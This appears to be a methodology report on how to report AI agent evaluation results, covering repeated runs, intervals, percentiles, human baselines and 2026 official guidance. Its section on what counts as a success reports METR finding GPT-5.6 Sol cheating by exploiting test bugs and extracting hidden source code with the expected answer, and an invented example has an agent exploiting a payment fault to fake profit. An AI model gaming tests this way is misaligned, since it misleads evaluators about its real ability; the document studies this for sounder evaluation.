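Naam argues that the gap between test and workplace performance is enormous. He estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's figure is a fifteenth of the 4 hours he gives for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks (derived), though that compares different models as well as different work. He also claims a larger gap, with METR-style estimates for today's models at 33 times OpenAI's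 figure for real tasks. That claim relies on predicting horizons from a general index of AI capability, which extends METR's results well beyond the tasks it has measured.

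## How to report the results

A useful report gives readers enough detail to redo the arithmetic and judge whether the comparison with people was fair. The ± figures on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard have no label, so readers can't tell how much each agent's results vary.

### What to include

A report on repeated runs needs:

- The score of every run. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is enough to state how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on. Readers can calculate every other summary from these counts, including pass@k and pass^k.
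- The number of tasks and the number of runs of each, stated separately. "400 runs" could mean 400 tasks or 20.
- The mean and the median, each with an interval. A large gap between them suggests that a few extreme runs drive the mean.
- The share of runs at or above the human baseline, with an interval.
- A low percentile chosen in advance, such as the 10th, which is the score that the worst tenth of runs fail to beat.
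- What went wrong in the failed runs, and how badly. A shop that earns $490 and a shop that emails its customers' card details to a stranger may both miss a $500 baseline.
- The agent's exact version, surrounding software and tools, and its limits on tokens, time and money.
- The stopping rule, and every excluded run with the reason.
- How many people set the baseline, who they were, and what pay, tools, time and attempts they had.

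Even a model's name and version don't fully identify it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities. For example, one may accept shorter inputs or store the model's numbers less precisely. The guidance therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, the test code version and all settings, and to keep full logs.

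Readers also need to know how the evaluator developed the agent's prompt. If the evaluator rewrites the prompt until the agent does well and then publishes that last score, the score partly reflects luck. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and saving the rest for the final result. With only one simulated shop, the closest equivalent is to tune on some random seeds and report results from others, though the prompt may still suit that shop better than any other.

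Each interval also needs a label for the type of accuracy it covers. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

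NIST also gives an example of equal averages with different variance. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their scores varied more from question to question. A reader would see this only if the report gave the within-task and between-task variance as well as the average.

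### Best and worst runs

Suppose a newer agent runs the invented shop 30 times, with a different seed each time. Its profits, from lowest to highest, are $0, $0, $60, $240, $410, $460, $490, $510, $530, $540, $560, $580, $590, $600, $610, $620, $640, $650, $660, $680, $700, $710, $730, $750, $770, $800, $830, $870, $920 and $1,010.

The best run made $1,010 and the worst made nothing. With only five runs, the best would have averaged about $831 and the worst about $265, calculated over all possible groups of five. More runs can only raise the best score and lower the worst, so comparing two agents' best or worst scores is fair only if the scores are based on the same number of runs. An evaluator with 30 runs of one agent and five of another can average the first agent's best and worst scores over all possible groups of five.

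Reporting a maximum has misled researchers before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examines a test in which learning algorithms play 26 Atari games. The developers of one algorithm, CURL, had used a scoring method similar to taking a maximum. This made CURL seem better than a rival called DER, whose developers had scored it differently. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's scoring method to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

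A percentile doesn't have this problem, because extra runs make it more accurate instead of more extreme. The newer agent's 10th percentile is $60, its third-lowest score. This estimate is rough, since the true value could plausibly be as high as $490 (derived). A 10th percentile is hardly worth calculating from five runs, because there is a 59% chance that none of them comes from the worst tenth.

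### The share of runs above each score

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a curve that shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored above it. The table gives some points on the curves for the invented shop's first agent, the newer agent and the ten people who set the baseline. All the values are derived.

| Profit | First agent (5 runs) | Newer agent (30 runs) | People (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
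| Above $0 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Above $250 | 60% | 87% | 90% |
| Above $500 | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Above $750 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Above $1,000 | 20% | 3% | 10% |
| Above $1,500 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The newer agent earns over $500 more often than people do, but it also more often earns nothing and less often earns over $1,000. When the curves cross like this, whether the agent or people look better depends on which score the reader cares about. The median is the score at which a curve crosses 50%, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean.

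The same method can combine several tasks if their scores share a scale. For the Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues set random play at 0 and the average person at 1. If random actions in a simulated shop earned $100 and the average person earned $500, an agent that earned $300 would score 0.5.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It reduces the effect of outliers, such as two algorithms' scores of over 50 on one Atari game, on a scale where a person scores 1. It also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

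The newer agent's mean score is $584, but its interquartile mean, which drops the seven lowest and seven highest scores, is $619 (both derived). The seven lowest scores come from the only seven runs that missed the baseline. Because the interquartile mean can leave out every failure in this way, it is a bad way to describe how dependable an agent is, though it is a good way to rank algorithms.

Another of their measures, the optimality gap, does the opposite. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, counting runs above the target as zero. With a target of $500, the gap is $61 for the newer agent and $170 for the first one (both derived).

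These tools are less useful with only five runs of one task. The curve then has only five steps. The share of runs above $500 is 20%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. The first agent's interquartile mean is $323, about half its ordinary mean of $610, but it is based on only three scores (all figures derived). Agarwal and colleagues had 26 games, so even five runs of each gave them 130 scores.

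They calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new sets of runs from the observed ones and measuring how much the result changes. On the 26 games, this worked well from about ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. They caution that bootstrapping is less useful for one task with few runs, because it assumes the observed runs represent all possible runs. For five runs of one shop, it is better to report all five scores.

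### What counts as a success

A rule about which runs count can change a result more than any choice of statistics. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

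| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the first interval is eight times its lower end (both ratios are derived). A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" could not tell how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

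Each of the three rules can bias the result. Counting a run in which the agent cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

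METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A report should therefore quote the agent's instructions and the rule for scoring cheating runs. The evaluator should set that rule before seeing the results, and also report the results under the other rules.

One run can change a conclusion. Suppose that in one of the newer agent's two $0 runs, the agent exploited a fault in the payment software and appeared to make $1,680, which the evaluator scored as $0. With that score, the mean is $584 and its 95% interval is $492 to $676, which includes the $500 baseline. If the $1,680 counted as profit, the mean would be $640 and the interval would be $530 to $750, entirely above the baseline (all derived).

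### Wording that fits the evidence

| Wording | Evidence needed | Does the newer agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "Has reached the human baseline" | At least one run at or above it, checked for grading errors and loopholes | Yes, in 23 of 30 runs |
| "Reaches the human baseline on average" | A 95% interval for the mean that lies entirely at or above the baseline | No, the interval starts at $492 |
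| "Reliably reaches the human baseline" | 95% confidence that the success rate is above a threshold set in advance. For 90%, this takes 29 successes in 29 runs or 45 in 46 | No, the runs only support "at least 60% of the time" |

The verdicts are derived, with the $500 baseline taken as exact. If "on average" refers to the success rate rather than the mean score, the report should make that clear. The exact 95% interval for the newer agent's success rate is 58% to 90%, entirely above one half, so "usually reaches the human baseline" would be accurate.

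"Reliably" is unclear without a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the job. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for work that a person oversees but not for work it does alone. The comment, whose writers include members of the team behind the reliability tracker, also advises evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable ability.

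### An example report

A report on the 30 runs could read as follows. The details are invented and the statistics derived.

> The agent usually reaches the human baseline of $500, but not reliably. It did so in 23 of 30 runs, or 77% (95% interval 58% to 90%). Its mean profit was $584 ($492 to $676) and its median was $615 ($540 to $700). Three runs ended at $60 or less. The appendix lists every score. Of the seven runs that fell short, three traded normally but slowly and earned $410 to $490. In two others, which earned $60 and $240, the agent stopped ordering stock after a late delivery. In another, the shop never made a sale. In the last, the agent exploited a fault in the payment software and appeared to make $1,680. Under a rule set before testing, this run counts as a failure with a profit of $0. Counting the money would give 24 successes and a mean of $640 ($530 to $750). The agent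 was version 2.1, with email, web search and a notebook, and a limit of 25 million tokens per run. The evaluator tuned its instructions on ten other seeds and fixed the number of runs at 30 in advance. One further run ended when a server crashed on the third day, and the evaluator replaced it. Counting it as a failure would give 23 successes in 31 runs. All runs used the same simulated shop, so the intervals do not apply to other businesses. The baseline is the median profit of ten people who answered an online advertisement, two of whom had managed real shops. Each person ran the shop once, without practice or a time limit, using the same tools as the agent, and received a flat fee of $200. Their profits ranged from $150 to $1,300, with a mean of $570. The agent's mean was $14 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −$238 to $266, so the test does not show whether the agent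 earns more or less than people on average.

The interval for the median runs from the tenth-lowest score to the tenth-highest, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. The interval for the difference in means is much wider than the agent's own interval, mainly because only ten people took part.

### Practice and official guidance in 2026

Some evaluators already report much of this. METR opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a summary that included the estimated 50% time horizon of 162 minutes and its range of 75 to 350 minutes. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, so readers can calculate an interval for the success rate themselves.

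METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information. Readers need to know this because a developer with such a right could in principle allow only favourable results to be published.

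Leaderboards and research papers can be less careful. Examples are Vending-Bench 2's conflicting run counts and Thinkingbox's two values of pass^20 for GPT-5.4.

Official guidance supports most of the list above, but it is weakest on agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to run each item several times, document the number of runs and report uncertainty. It also asks them to state how they combined the runs, because pass@k and an average measure different things. It recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk, and says that human baselines should also be statistically robust. But its guidance sets no minimum number of runs and formally excludes tests of agents, for which it refers readers to other documents, including a NIST draft and the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

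NIST published its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agents and has three parts, on choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. The draft's reporting advice, as described in Princeton University's comment, is that evaluators should qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. They may also release transcripts, which the draft calls an emerging practice.

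The Princeton researchers mainly recommend that the NIST draft treat reliability as a theme throughout, not as an optional extra. They also object that the draft, to which the international guidance refers evaluators of agents, presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their view, repeated runs should be a basic requirement because they separate predictable failures from random ones. They also want reports to include the variance between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

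The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act offers little guidance on what that involves. They think regulators are deliberately avoiding detailed rules because such rules would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker reason for not requiring providers to report the number of runs, which a report on any test could include.

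### Cost and the wish for one number

Thorough testing can cost too much, a problem Agarwal and colleagues also faced. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics chip. On a smaller set of 26 games, they found that reliable conclusions from median scores would take 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research projects. They doubted that faster computers would help, because researchers move on to more demanding tests. They seem to have been right so far, since one simulated year of GPT-6 Astra's shop costs $810.

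They recommended reporting the uncertainty in however many runs researchers can afford, and publishing the score from every run. Listing the scores takes almost no space. All 30 of the newer agent's scores fit in one sentence, so an evaluator with only five runs can easily include them all.

Transcripts are riskier to publish than scores because future models may train on them and learn the test. The international guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. The Princeton researchers, however, consider transcripts essential for finding rule violations, such as wrong refunds, that don't show up in a final score. An evaluator can publish all the scores and show the transcripts only to outside reviewers, but the public then has to trust those reviewers.

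Incentives may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that more rigorous statistics usually lead to more modest claims, which gives researchers a reason to avoid rigour. They suggest that conferences and reviewers should demand more of it, and point to a 2021 conference checklist that included a question about whether authors had reported error bars.

Readers often want one number, and a company choosing between ten agents can't study ten curves. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the summary used, so the choice of number may determine which agent comes first. That choice should depend on how the result will be used. For example, the owner of a thousand shops could use mean profit.

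The best short way to report human-level performance on one task is a count, such as "reached the human baseline in 23 of 30 runs". This is as easy to read as "77%" and also shows the number of runs. A figure of 77% could describe 10 of 13 runs, with an exact 95% interval of 46% to 95%, or 770 of 1,000 runs, with an interval of 74% to 80% (derived).
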